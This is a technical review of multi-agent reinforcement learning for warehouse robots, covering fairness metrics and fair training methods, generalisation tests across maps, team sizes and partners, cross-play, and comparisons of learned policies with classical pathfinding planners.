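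Agents' rewards can look nearly equal even when their arrival times differ widely. In the goal-reaching games of the 2015 NegoSI study, an agent that arrives in step 10 without a collision earns 91, and one that arrives in step 30 earns 71. Jain's fairness index is 0.985 for these rewards but 0.80 for the arrival times. The index is higher for the rewards because both include the same 100 for reaching the goal, and Jain and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to every share raises the index whenever the shares are unequal. The average rewards on GW_nju, which are part of the evidence for the claim that NegoSI is fair, would have an index above 0.9999.

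The index also requires amounts that aren't negative, which rules out many rewards with penalties for steps or collisions.

Another choice is the period over which to add up the amounts. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two players who choose between a film and a ballet. They get nothing if they go to different events. If both go to the film, player X gets 2 and player Y gets 1. If both go to the ballet, X gets 1 and Y gets 2. If X decides in all ten rounds, X ends up with 20 and Y with 10. If they take turns deciding, both get 15. Each round is equally unfair in both cases, but taking turns makes the totals equal without lowering the sum.

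#### When all agents receive the same reward

Under a fully shared reward, every agent has the same return R, so Jain's index of the returns is

(nR)² / (n × nR²) = 1.

The Gini coefficient is 0 for the same reason. If team B's robots all received 1 for each delivery the team made, each would have a return of 40 and the index would be perfect, even if one robot made all 40 deliveries and the other three never moved. An index of returns therefore can't measure fairness under a shared reward, so researchers have to compare something measured separately for each robot, such as its deliveries.

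Training on a shared reward also doesn't favor team A over team B. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) trained four agents on the team's average return in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans the river, and recorded how many apples each agent ate. One agent learned to take most of them, while another mainly cleaned. Jain's fairness index for the apples eaten was 0.43.

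### Training agents to share

In Kim and Sycara's own method, FCGrad, each agent estimates two gradients, which are the directions in which to change its network to increase its own return and the team's average return. If the gradients are compatible, the agent follows a weighted mixture of them. If they conflict, it follows the gradient for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that works against the other gradient.

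Suppose a network has only two parameters. The agent's gradient is (2, −1) and the team's is (0, 1), so their second components have opposite signs. If the agent is earning less than the team average, FCGrad moves the parameters in the direction (2, 0). A small enough step in this direction raises the agent's return without lowering the team's.

The researchers tested the method on three games, with four training runs each. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents started closer to the apples than the others. In Unfair Coins, a green agent and a red agent collect coins, and 15 out of 16 coins are green. An agent earns 1 for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

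The table gives Jain's index for five training methods. Inequity aversion reduces an agent's reward when others earn more or less than it does. PCGrad removes conflicts between gradients but doesn't favour the lower return.

| Training | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team average | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.882 |
| Own reward | 0.498 | 0.515 | 0.936 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.942 | 0.497 | 0.973 |
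| PCGrad | 0.994 | 0.572 | 0.965 |
| FCGrad | 0.999 | 0.835 | 0.959 |

FCGrad was the fairest method in Unfair Coins and Cleanup. In Harvest, inequity aversion scored higher for fairness, but its agents collected few apples. FCGrad looks fairer than PCGrad in Harvest by the Gini coefficient (0.093 against 0.101) but less fair by Jain's index. In Unfair Coins, one value of Jain's index is 0.498. With two agents, the index can fall below 0.5 only if one of them has a negative return, so penalties must have pushed an agent below zero in at least one run. The indices for this game therefore need some caution.

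In Unfair Coins, equalising the two agents' returns lowers their total by 44%. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 from 16 coins and the red agent earns 1. Each green coin that the red agent takes instead lowers the green agent's return by 3 (the coin and the penalty) and raises the red agent's by 1. The returns are equal after 3.5 such coins on average, when each agent has 4.5 and the total is 9 instead of 16. In Cleanup, by contrast, Kim and Sycara found that FCGrad's average return was comparable to that of training on the team average, and in Harvest it was higher.

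#### Giving more weight to agents that earn less

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, change the team's objective instead. Their agents maximise the sum of

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x if α = 1,

where x is an agent's expected return plus a small constant. The effect of a small gain is proportional to 1/x^α. If two agents expect returns of 20 and 5, a gain for the poorer one counts twice as much with α = 0.5, four times as much with α = 1 and eight times as much with α = 1.5. With α = 0, the objective is the ordinary total.

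The study applied this objective to two learning methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, and compared them with the same methods trained on the total. In Harvest, the fair versions had lower Gini coefficients and seemed to collect slightly more apples. In Cleanup, they were also fairer but collected only minimally more apples, and an earlier fair method, FMAPPO, seemed to do better. Higher values of α generally led to more equal shares, but training became unstable when α was above 1, because it depended heavily on the agents that were learning worst. With α = 1.5, the fair version of HAPPO had sharp drops in apples collected in Cleanup.

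The study's curves are weaker evidence than a table of final scores would be. Their shaded bands show the highest and lowest values within a moving window rather than the variation between training runs, so a small advantage in apples could be due to chance.

#### Sharing the labour

Equal rewards don't imply equal work. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore measure both. An agent in their study maximises

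(α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' returns. A lower α makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ makes it care more about equality. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, returns of 4 and 16 are worth 10, the same as returns of 10 and 10. With ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 9.

The researchers trained pairs of agents ten times on a version of Cleanup in which half of all cleaning attempts fail. In the last column, 1 means both agents cleaned equally often and 0 means one agent did all the cleaning.

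| Training | Reward per step | Cleaning actions per step | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Team average | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Pairs trained on the team average cleaned almost as much in total as pairs with altruistic and fair preferences, but one agent did all the cleaning and the pair earned 42% less. With altruistic and fair preferences, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs. The fairness term seems to explain the more even split, since lowering ρ made both rewards and cleaning more equal without significantly changing the total amount of cleaning.

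In Harvest, the new preferences again led to the highest reward per step, 0.72 compared with 0.58 for training on the team average. Selfish agents had the most equal rewards, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality, but earned only 0.49 per step. This comparison uses a single random seed, so it can't establish a ranking.

#### Is fairness free?

Fair methods matched or beat training on the team's reward in most of the Harvest and Cleanup comparisons. A fairness objective can't raise the highest total a team could earn, so if fair agents earn more than agents trained to maximise the total, the latter haven't found the best policy. Fairness may have helped these agents learn, perhaps by keeping one of them from becoming the permanent cleaner, but the results don't show that the best possible team would be equally fair. In Unfair Coins, where simple arithmetic gives the best total,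 fairness substantially reduces what the team earns. To measure that loss in a warehouse, researchers would need to compare the fair agents' total with a strong planner's.

The trade-off between fairness and efficiency is easier to control if a designer can adjust it after training. In Kumar and Yeoh's method, trained agents send Q-values for their possible actions to a central program that allocates resources. The program adds an estimate of how much each action would improve fairness, and a weight sets how much fairness counts relative to efficiency. Suppose two robots have made 12 and 8 deliveries and either could take the next order. Giving it to the first robot raises the variance of their deliveries from 4 to 6.25, and giving it to the second lowers it to 2.25. If the first robot is much closer, the program can still choose it when the weight on fairness is low. Kumar and Yeoh tested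 their method on ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation, not on warehouse robots.

### Searching for unfair episodes

A team that shares its reward evenly on average may still leave an agent with nothing in some episodes. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, look for such episodes in trained teams. Their program runs a team from random starting positions and uses a classifier to predict which episodes are likely to be unfair. It keeps episodes that have a high predicted risk and in which the agents' choice of actions was uncertain, since a small change might alter the outcome. It then varies these episodes, for example by moving the agents partway through and continuing from there. An episode counts as a failure only if its measured Jain's index is at or below a threshold.

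The researchers tested IQL and QMIX teams in three environments, with a stated budget of 18,000 episodes per search and ten searches each. The table gives IQL's average number of failures. GMT is a rival tool that generates unusual starting positions.

| Environment | Threshold | Random testing | GMT | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle navigation | 0.80 | 84 | 546 | 1,127 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.67 | 4,702 | 6,576 | 20,592 |
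| Predator-Prey | 0.80 | 883 | 499 | 4,523 |

FairTest also found the most failures for QMIX in all three environments, but its failure count in LBF is higher than the number of episodes in the budget. The budget may leave out the 7,500 candidates that the program runs at the start of each of its three rounds. Including them would bring the total to 40,500 episodes and FairTest's failure rate in LBF to 51%, a smaller but still considerable lead over random testing's 26%.

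The LBF failures are also less serious than they seem, because many may only reflect which agents started near the food. The game has three agents and three food items, and the threshold of 0.67 corresponds to one agent getting nothing while the other two share equally. If the items had equal value and each agent were equally likely to collect any given item alone, at least one agent would get nothing in 78% of episodes.

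The agents' levels (1, 1 and 2) also affect the index. Under the game's usual reward rule, agents that load an item together share the reward in proportion to their levels. Even if all three take part in every pickup, they receive 25%, 25% and 50% of the reward, and Jain's index is 0.89.

FairTest gives designers a set of situations to inspect or use in further training. It does not change the policies, so its results do not show what repairing them would require.

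### Who is affected by an unequal split

One might object that robots have no interests, so it isn't unfair to them that team B's least active robot makes one delivery while its busiest makes 25. If both teams fill the same orders equally fast, the operator has no obvious reason to prefer team A.

Wang and Xie reply that an idle robot wastes capacity and leaves more work for the others. This is true when orders are waiting, but throughput would then already show the loss. The better reasons for measuring fairness separately concern people and machines. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022) train dozens of simulated robots and human pickers towards a common objective. That objective doesn't stop a policy from giving one picker most of the long walks. The robots can also treat customers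 unequally by repeatedly postponing orders for items on distant shelves.

A system designer can care about how work and reward are shared even if the agents don't. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) treats efficiency, fairness and the agents' comfort as separate goals, and notes that fairness can be judged from the designer's point of view.

Researchers should measure how evenly deliveries are shared among stations as well as among robots, because an even split among robots doesn't help the people at a station that receives too few. Suppose four robots make 10 deliveries each, but 35 of the 40 shelves go to one station and 5 to another, although both have equally many orders. Jain's index, which is 1 when all shares are equal, is 1 for the robots and 0.64 for the stations.

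It is useful to compare how far each robot drives, because one that drives much further than the others will probably need maintenance sooner. If the robots are interchangeable, an operator can swap their roles between shifts, so their distances should be compared over weeks or months. Late orders don't even out in the same way, because a customer whose order is late doesn't benefit when someone else's is late the next day. None of the fairness experiments above measured wear or the workload of human pickers, so these arguments are plausible but untested.

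#### When equal shares are wasteful

Splitting work equally can reduce output when agents differ in ability or position. Suppose robot A serves nearby shelves and makes a delivery every 20 steps, while robot B serves distant ones and needs 60 steps. In 600 steps they make 30 and 10 deliveries, and Jain's index is 0.8. If A stops after 10 deliveries, the index rises to 1, but the team's output falls by half.

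Jain and colleagues anticipated this problem. When some users deserve more than others, they divide each user's amount by that user's entitlement and apply the index to the results. If A is entitled to 30 deliveries and B to 10, both robots get exactly what they are entitled to, and the index is 1 without any loss of output. Entitlements could also reflect a robot's speed, a station's capacity or the number of orders a customer has placed. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) uses a simulator in which stations have limited capacity and humans and robots have different abilities, so equal shares would make little sense.

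Researchers have to set the entitlements before they see the results, because if they base the entitlements on what each robot delivered, even team B gets a perfect score.

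## Tests on new maps, team sizes and partners

Most of the scores so far come from testing teams on the same task they trained on. A team can do well on such a test by learning things that are true only of that task.

An RWARE robot can use its coordinates to learn a rule such as "when carrying a shelf at (4, 7), turn left". This works as well as knowing how to look for a workstation, but only while the workstations stay in the same place. Pshenitsyn and colleagues point out that RWARE's fixed layouts don't require agents to cope with new maps. They add that agents in the original StarCraft benchmark can even ignore their observations and memorise the best sequence of actions for each map.

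A policy can also depend on team size. Two robots in a warehouse can each take the shortest route and rarely meet, but 32 robots that do this may jam the aisles. A policy can depend on its partners' habits too. In the corridor example, robot 2 may have learned to wait only because its partner always went first.

Running more test episodes on the training task doesn't show how well robots would handle a new map, team size or set of partners. RWARE draws new requests in every episode, but the layout, number of robots and partners stay the same. A robot that has memorised the layout can therefore score as well as one that could find its way around any warehouse.

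Telling these robots apart requires changing the map, the team size or the partners, preferably one at a time. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) calls for test protocols that separate new teammates from new layouts. If both change at once, a drop in the score could come from either.

### Training on several warehouses

Hidaoui and colleagues studied whether training on more tasks helps a team with tasks it has never seen. Their models learned offline, from recorded episodes and without access to the simulator. The recordings came from teams at different stages of learning, so they include both good and poor play.

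In RWARE, the training and test tasks were:

| | Tasks | Warehouse sizes | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | Tiny, small, medium, extra-large | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Test, familiar sizes | 7 | Tiny, small, medium, extra-large | 16 or 32 |
| Test, new sizes | 5 | Large, giant, colossal, titanic | 16 or 32 |

One model chooses actions for the whole team, one robot at a time. Each choice can depend on every robot's observations and on the actions already chosen. To let the model handle teams of different sizes, the researchers filled the places of absent robots with zeros and left these places out of the training calculations. They also shuffled the list of robots so that the model couldn't link a role to a place in it. Without these two steps, test scores in RWARE fell by about 16%.

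The score for a test task is the model's return divided by the best return of a team that trained directly on that task. The table gives the average scores over all test tasks in four environments. In Connector, agents draw lines across a grid without blocking each other. SMAX is a simplified version of the StarCraft battles. BC-Sable imitates the recorded actions, while Oryx and CQL-Sable also learn from the rewards.

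| | RWARE | LBF | Connector | SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| CQL-Sable | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| BC-Sable | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Average gain over training on one task | 5.4× | 1.3× | 2.9× | 3.2× |

The three RWARE scores average 0.54. If this is 5.4 times the average for models that trained on a single task, those models scored about 0.10, which means they made about a tenth as many deliveries as teams that trained on the test tasks.

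As the researchers trained models on more RWARE tasks, the models did worse on the training tasks but better, almost without exception, on the test tasks. Choosing a model by its training scores alone would therefore have favoured one trained on fewer tasks.

Adding more recordings of the same tasks helped much less. For the tiny warehouse with two robots, the datasets ranged from 7.5 million to 37.4 million time steps. Larger RWARE datasets improved the training scores, but the test scores levelled off. Larger networks improved both, at least up to 6.2 million parameters.

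Hidaoui and colleagues explain these results with an upper bound on how far a policy's return on a new task can fall below the best possible return:

shortfall ≤ ε + 2L · d.

Here ε is a limit on the policy's shortfall on the training tasks, d is the distance from the new task to the most similar training task, and L is a limit on how much any policy's return can change per unit of distance. If ε is 1 delivery, L is 10 and d is 0.3, the shortfall on the new task is at most 7 deliveries. Adding a training task at a distance of 0.1 lowers this limit to 3 deliveries if ε stays the same. More recordings of the old tasks can reduce only ε.

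The bound assumes that similar tasks give similar returns, and the researchers acknowledge that this can fail when a task's structure changes abruptly. For instance, one extra shelf could close the only aisle to a workstation.

The study can't show how much a new layout matters by itself, because every RWARE test also had at least twice as many robots as any training task. Two of the four LBF tests come closer to isolating the effect of a new map, since they combine a new grid size with numbers of agents and food items that also occur in training, but the LBF scores in the table are averages over all four tests. Tang and colleagues' tests of their warehouse planners are easier to interpret because they changed one factor at a time.

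The scores also don't show how many robots were working. In a medium-sized warehouse with 32 robots, one model sent robots that had finished their work to the bottom right corner, out of the way of the others. This is sensible in the Jumanji version of RWARE, where a collision ends the episode, but an operator who had paid for 32 robots would want to know how many the warehouse needs.

### CAMAR's three levels

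CAMAR, the simulator with continuous movement, has a test protocol with three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | One of 12 settings | The same setting with new starts and goals |
| Medium | One of 12 settings | All 12 settings |
| Hard | Any maps outside the MovingAI collection | Street maps from that collection, with varying numbers of agents |

Six of the 12 settings have randomly placed obstacles and six have mazes. Each group combines two team sizes, 8 and 32 agents, with three difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard), which depend on the density of the obstacles or how connected the maze's rooms are. For the easy and medium levels, researchers train a separate model on each setting, with three seeds. They report interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals, and at the hard level they also plot each measure against the number of agents.

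The medium score is easiest to interpret next to the easy one, because the 12 test settings include the one used for training. Suppose method A scores 1.0 on its training setting and 0.5 on each of the other 11, while method B scores 0.54 on all 12. Both average 0.54 at the medium level. At the easy level, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.54, so comparing the two levels shows that A's score halves when the setting changes.

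Pshenitsyn and colleagues tested their models on seen and unseen tasks. The table shows some of the success rates, defined here as the share of agents at their goals when the episode ends.

| Method | Random obstacles | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| IPPO | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| MADDPG | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| RRT* planner | 0.68 | 0.69 |

RRT* finds a route by growing a tree of randomly chosen points, and a simple controller steers the agent along that route. The planner uses the whole map but doesn't account for the other agents. It still did better than every learned method in the mazes, while MAPPO did best on maps with random obstacles. Giving MAPPO information from the planner's routes hardly changed its success rate (0.83 and 0.56).

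The paper doesn't separate these results by level, so they don't show how well any method performs on new maps. It also gives no results for the hard level, the only one that requires test maps to come from a different source than the training maps.

Simulators that generate maps, such as CAMAR and POGEMA, make it easy to test agents on maps they haven't seen, but a new map from the same generator is only a mild change. Two generated maps with 15% of their area blocked have obstacles in different places, but an agent that sees only what is nearby will meet much the same gaps and corners in both. A street map, by contrast, may have long walls and dead ends that never occurred in training. All of CAMAR's built-in maps have fixed obstacles, so none of the three levels tests how agents react to something that moves unexpectedly, such as a forklift.

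### Partners and the cross-play matrix

Cross-play tests an agent with partners from a different training run. Suppose an experimenter trains two teams for the corridor task. On team A, robot 1 always enters the corridor first and robot 2 gives way. Team B does the reverse. Both teams finish in seven steps and earn the full return of 2.

The experimenter now freezes the policies and tries every combination of a robot 1 and a robot 2. Each cell of the cross-play matrix contains the average return of one combination:

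| | Robot 2 from team A | Robot 2 from team B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 from team A | 2 | 0 |
| Robot 1 from team B | 0 | 2 |

If robot 1 comes from team A and robot 2 from team B, both keep trying to enter the corridor and block each other until the step limit. If the teams are swapped, both robots wait until the step limit.

The diagonal holds the original teams' scores, and their average, 2, is the training-partner score. The average of the other cells, 0, is the cross-play score. Averaging the whole matrix would give 1, which matches neither score. That average would also depend on the number of teams, because the diagonal is half of a 2 × 2 matrix but a twentieth of a 20 × 20 one.

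A robot can avoid the problem by being less predictable. Suppose robots from team C enter the empty corridor with probability 0.5 in each step, and back off if the other robot gets in first. Whether their partner comes from team A, B or C, exactly one robot enters in half of the attempts, so the pair loses one step on average and finishes in about eight steps instead of seven. Team C's robots earn a return of 2 with every partner, but a test with only training partners would rank them last.

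*ConventionPlay* (2026) points out that cooperative tasks often have several solutions, so agents from separately trained teams may be incompatible. It compares an agent that can adapt to its partner's convention to a multilingual person who uses whichever language the other person speaks.

#### When one partner does all the work

Teams can also fail in cross-play because their agents have learned to rely on someone else's effort. Qu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two robots each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and each robot that works loses 0.4. Suppose only robot 1 works in team A and only robot 2 works in team B. Each team earns 1.6 in total, 0.6 for the robot that works and 1 for the one that doesn't. If the experimenter pairs the two workers, they earn 1.2 in total because both work when one would be enough. The two idle robots earn nothing if they are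 paired.

In a cooking game that penalizes agents for every move, one cook in teams trained with IPPO avoided moving and left the work to the other. The cross-play matrix looked like a checkerboard because pairs with two idle cooks did badly.

### Twenty warehouse teams

To make agents less dependent on their partners, Qu and colleagues developed strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO). During training, an adversary takes the place of an agent's partners. In simplified form, it tries to minimise

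(the agent's expected return) + (1/τ) × (the difference between the adversary's behaviour and the real partners' behaviour),

where the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The adversary therefore behaves like a worse version of the real partners. A higher τ makes it cheaper to deviate from them. If the difference is 2, the second term is 2 for τ = 1 but only 0.1 for τ = 20, the value in the warehouse experiment.

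The experiment used RWARE's tiny warehouse with four robots in the easy setting. The researchers trained ten teams with IPPO and ten with SRPO for 20 million steps each, and added a bonus of 0.01 when a robot first picked up a requested shelf. All robots on a team shared one network. They then paired the policies from all 20 runs, with two robots in each team using one policy and two using the other.

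The resulting matrix has 400 cells, of which 20 are on the diagonal, 180 combine two different runs of the same method, and 200 combine an IPPO run with an SRPO run. The meaning of a cross-play average therefore depends on whether it includes the mixed-method teams.

In teams of four with their training partners, SRPO's robots did no worse than IPPO's, so the extra robustness didn't reduce performance on the original task. In teams of ten, six more than in training, SRPO did much better than IPPO, both with training partners and in cross-play. When all ten robots come from the same training run, only the team size is new, so SRPO's advantage there can't come from coping with unfamiliar policies. Its robots may have learned to handle others that get in their way.

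It is less clear why SRPO helps in a warehouse. Qu and colleagues have a theory of why it stops agents from leaving the work to others, but the theory applies to games that penalize effort, and RWARE doesn't penalize movement. They also don't expect SRPO to improve scores with training partners in every task. In a game where two agents chase a third, SRPO did better than IPPO with new partners but slightly worse with training partners, so IPPO would have looked like the better choice in the usual test, which only uses training partners.

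SRPO roughly doubles training time for the same number of simulated steps, but robots that share a network can also share one adversary, which reduces the extra time.

### Unfamiliar partners, people and faulty robots

New partners, like new maps, can differ only slightly from those seen in training. In the warehouse study, the IPPO and SRPO robots all trained on the same task with networks of the same size, so even a partner from another run had similar training.

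*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) compared agents trained with different pools of artificial partners. Almost all of the test partners were new to the agents. Agents from two common training methods still depended on the procedure that had produced their training partners. Agents trained with slow and inconsistent partners didn't show this dependence, and their returns with competent partners didn't differ significantly from those of the other two groups.

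Variety seems to matter more than quantity for both partners and warehouses. In their cooking game, Qu and colleagues also trained an agent with 30 frozen partners, saved at three stages of each of ten training runs. The agent did worse than SRPO, and the researchers attribute this to similarity among the ten runs' policies.

None of the partners in the RWARE study were people. Biswas and colleagues paired agents with people in Overcooked, but a warehouse worker can do things that a cook in the game can't, such as stepping into an aisle or leaving a trolley there. Hidaoui and colleagues' models would be difficult to test with independent partners because a single model chooses every robot's actions. To add a robot from another manufacturer, an operator would have to extend the model to handle a robot it doesn't control.

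The partners in the RWARE study also always worked as intended, whereas a robot with a flat battery may block an aisle indefinitely and can't respond to others. An experimenter could test how a team copes with this by freezing one robot in a random aisle for 50 steps and counting how many fewer deliveries the other robots make. If they lose far more deliveries than the frozen robot would usually have made, the team can't work around a breakdown, even if it does well in cross-play.

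## Comparison with planners and with physical warehouses

A learned method can beat other learned methods and still be a poor way to run a warehouse. In one of POGEMA's lifelong tests, QMIX completed 82% more tasks per time step than IQL, but the planner RHCR completed 2.4 times as many as QMIX. Someone who studies learning may want to know why QMIX did better than IQL, but an operator who needs routes has little reason to choose either when a planner that performs better is available.

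### POGEMA's twelve methods

Skrynnik and colleagues compared twelve methods. Five are general MARL methods (IQL, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and MAMBA). Another five are specific to pathfinding and combine learning with search or with communication between agents: DCC and SCRIMP for one-shot problems, and Follower, MATS-LP and Switcher (in two versions) for lifelong ones.

The other two, LaCAM and RHCR, are planners. LaCAM solves one-shot problems by searching through arrangements of the whole team, generating them one at a time instead of listing them all. It finds a solution whenever one exists. RHCR handles lifelong problems. It plans a route for every robot but prevents collisions only within a limited number of steps, then replans.

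The researchers used six sets of maps.

| Map set | Size in cells | Maps | Agents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 17 × 17 to 21 × 21 | 128 | 8–64 | Performance on familiar kinds of map |
| Mazes | 17 × 17 to 21 × 21 | 128 | 8–64 | Performance on familiar kinds of map |
| Warehouse | 33 × 46 | 1 | 32–192 | Growth in runtime |
| Puzzles | 5 × 5 | 16 | 2–4 | Cooperation |
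| Pieces of city maps | 64 × 64 | 128 | 64–256 | Performance on unfamiliar kinds of map |
| Whole city maps | 256 × 256 | 8 | 1 | Finding a route alone |

Three of POGEMA's six scores (performance, cooperation and unfamiliar maps) are relative to the best method in the comparison. In the lifelong mode, each is the method's throughput divided by the best throughput, so a score of 1 means that no other tested method did better, though a higher throughput may still be possible.

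#### One-shot results

LaCAM scored best on performance, cooperation and unfamiliar maps. Its lead is clearest on the puzzles because they involve at most four agents on 25 cells.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average sum of costs |
|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | 100% | 20.8 |
| SCRIMP | 85% | 77.9 |
| DCC | 74% | 93.5 |
| QPLEX | 51% | 234.8 |
| IQL | 47% | 250.0 |
| VDN | 45% | 242.4 |
| MAMBA | 40% | 173.6 |
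| QMIX | 35% | 253.3 |

The paper's main text says MAMBA cooperated best of the five general methods, but its appendix says QMIX did. In the table, QPLEX solved the most puzzles, MAMBA had the lowest sum of costs, and QMIX did worst on both measures.

MAMBA and the other four general methods solved none of the problems on the pieces of city maps. An episode fails if even one agent is not at its goal, and the smallest team had 64 agents, so some agents may still have arrived. If each of 64 agents independently had a 95% chance of being at its goal, the team would succeed in about 4% of episodes. In the lifelong mode, where every arrival counts, 64 MAMBA agents completed 1.02 tasks per step on the same maps, about 65% of RHCR's throughput.

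#### Lifelong results

RHCR did best on every measure in the lifelong mode except how fast its runtime grew. The table gives each method's average throughput as a percentage of RHCR's.

| Method | City pieces, 64 agents | City pieces, 256 agents | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS-LP | 100% | 91% | 73% |
| Follower | 96% | 94% | 59% |
| QPLEX | 94% | 82% | 40% |
| QMIX | 87% | 79% | 42% |
| ASwitcher | 80% | 74% | 30% |
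| VDN | 71% | 56% | 27% |
| IQL | 70% | 46% | 23% |
| MAMBA | 65% | 48% | 25% |

With 64 agents on a city map, most agents seldom meet, so several learned methods come close to the planner. These methods fall much further behind on the puzzles, where agents have to make way for each other. A benchmark with a lot of free space can therefore make a policy that coordinates badly look nearly as good as a planner.

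#### A score that rises when routes get worse

POGEMA also has a pathfinding score, which tests a single agent on a whole city map. Skrynnik and colleagues describe the score as higher when the route is closer to optimal, but the formula they print is

path cost / optimal path cost.

LaCAM always found the optimal route and averaged 179.8 steps, compared with 189.6 for DCC and 1,114.2 for VDN. The printed formula, applied to these averages, gives LaCAM 1, DCC 1.05 and VDN 6.20, so the method with the longest routes scores highest. The inverse of the formula gives 1, 0.95 and 0.16, which fits the description.

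The published chart's scale ends at 100, so the researchers probably used the inverse of the printed formula, and only the printed version is wrong. The April 2025 version of the paper still contains the error. Anyone who implements the score from the paper should invert the fraction.

Route lengths can also depend heavily on the training setup. QPLEX averaged 795 steps on these maps in the one-shot comparison and 181 in the lifelong one, although the test problems were the same. The agents received different observations in the two comparisons, and the lifelong one used observations from Follower, which were developed for lifelong pathfinding.

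### Is the comparison fair to learned methods?

The planners arguably have an easier job, because they know every robot's position and goal and choose all moves together, while most of the learned policies act on what each agent can observe. All the learned methods except the Switchers had information about obstacles beyond their field of view, so knowledge of the map isn't the main difference.

The objection matters if robots have to work without a central computer, for example because their connection is unreliable. But if one computer already tracks all robots and assigns their orders, a planner can use the same information, and the operator has no reason to withhold it. More training might also have helped the general methods, most of which trained for only a million steps.

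A more recent approach comes much closer to RHCR. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) describes a network that computes one set of scores for the whole map, which all agents use to choose their routes. This avoids repeating the same calculation for neighbouring agents. On small random maps with 8 to 64 agents, the policies reached 95% to 99% of RHCR's throughput. Without retraining, they also ran on 256 × 256 maps with 2,000 to 20,000 agents.

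A policy that gets 97% of a planner's throughput isn't useful where the planner is fast enough. It could be useful with thousands of robots, where RHCR becomes too slow, but the right comparison there is a planner built for large fleets, such as PIBT.

### Learning which robot plans first

Learning can also improve a planner instead of replacing it. Zheng and colleagues applied it to prioritised planning, which routes robots one at a time, giving each the best path that avoids the paths of the robots before it. In the corridor example, robot 1 plans first and drives straight across. Robot 2 then finds a path that lets robot 1 pass, which gives the seven-step solution. On a crowded floor, a robot late in the order may find no free path. For 120 robots there are about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ possible orders.

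In their system, a network reads every robot's shortest path to its coming goals and proposes five orders. The planner computes paths under each order and chooses the order with the lowest

(total path length + 100 × number of robots without a free path) / number of robots.

The planner computes paths 20 steps ahead, the robots carry out the first five steps, and then it plans again. If some paths in the chosen plan still conflict, a repair routine makes robots wait. The paper also prints the formula with a minus sign in front, which would make the planner choose the worst order.

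The researchers trained the network with reinforcement learning, penalizing the distance robots still had to travel, robots that stood still, and robots without a free path. Training took up to four days on one GPU, and each fleet size had its own network.

#### Throughput

The tests used two simulated floors, a dense version of an Amazon fulfilment centre and one shaped like a warehouse by Symbotic, an automation company that employs two of the paper's authors. Obstacles cover 57% of the Symbotic floor. The table shows the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 steps.

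| Method | Amazon, 80 robots | Amazon, 120 robots | Symbotic, 80 robots | Symbotic, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RH-PBS | 22.1 | 3.4 | **20.8** | 1.8 |
| PIBT | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| WPPL | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Prioritised planning, random orders | 30.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| Prioritised planning, learned orders | **31.8** | **25.6** | 18.4 | **11.3** |

RH-PBS is a version of RHCR, and WPPL won the 2023 League of Robot Runners. RH-PBS did best on the Symbotic floor with 80 robots, but its performance collapsed with 120 because it couldn't find good plans within its one-second limit. A planner that leads one comparison can therefore be a weak baseline in another with more robots or less planning time.

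With 120 robots, learned orders led to 8% more completed tasks than WPPL on the Amazon floor and 13% more on the Symbotic one. The second difference is less certain because the ranges overlap, at 11.3 ± 2.2 for learned orders and 10.1 ± 1.3 for WPPL.

Random orders are the best comparison for judging the effect of learning, because everything else stays the same. Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 25%. In their tables, the average is about 29% when the planner tries one order at a time and 19% when it tries five. Random ordering benefits more from extra attempts, so more computation can also provide part of the network's gain.

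An operator can also choose the fleet size, so the next table gives each method's highest total throughput over 800 steps and the number of robots it needed.

| Method | Amazon, tasks | Robots | Symbotic, tasks | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned orders | 3,364 | 120 | 1,740 | 100 |
| Random orders | 3,170 | 120 | 1,611 | 100 |
| WPPL | 3,132 | 120 | 1,389 | 120 |
| RH-PBS | 2,343 | 60 | 1,666 | 80 |
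| PIBT | 1,939 | 140 | 477 | 60 |

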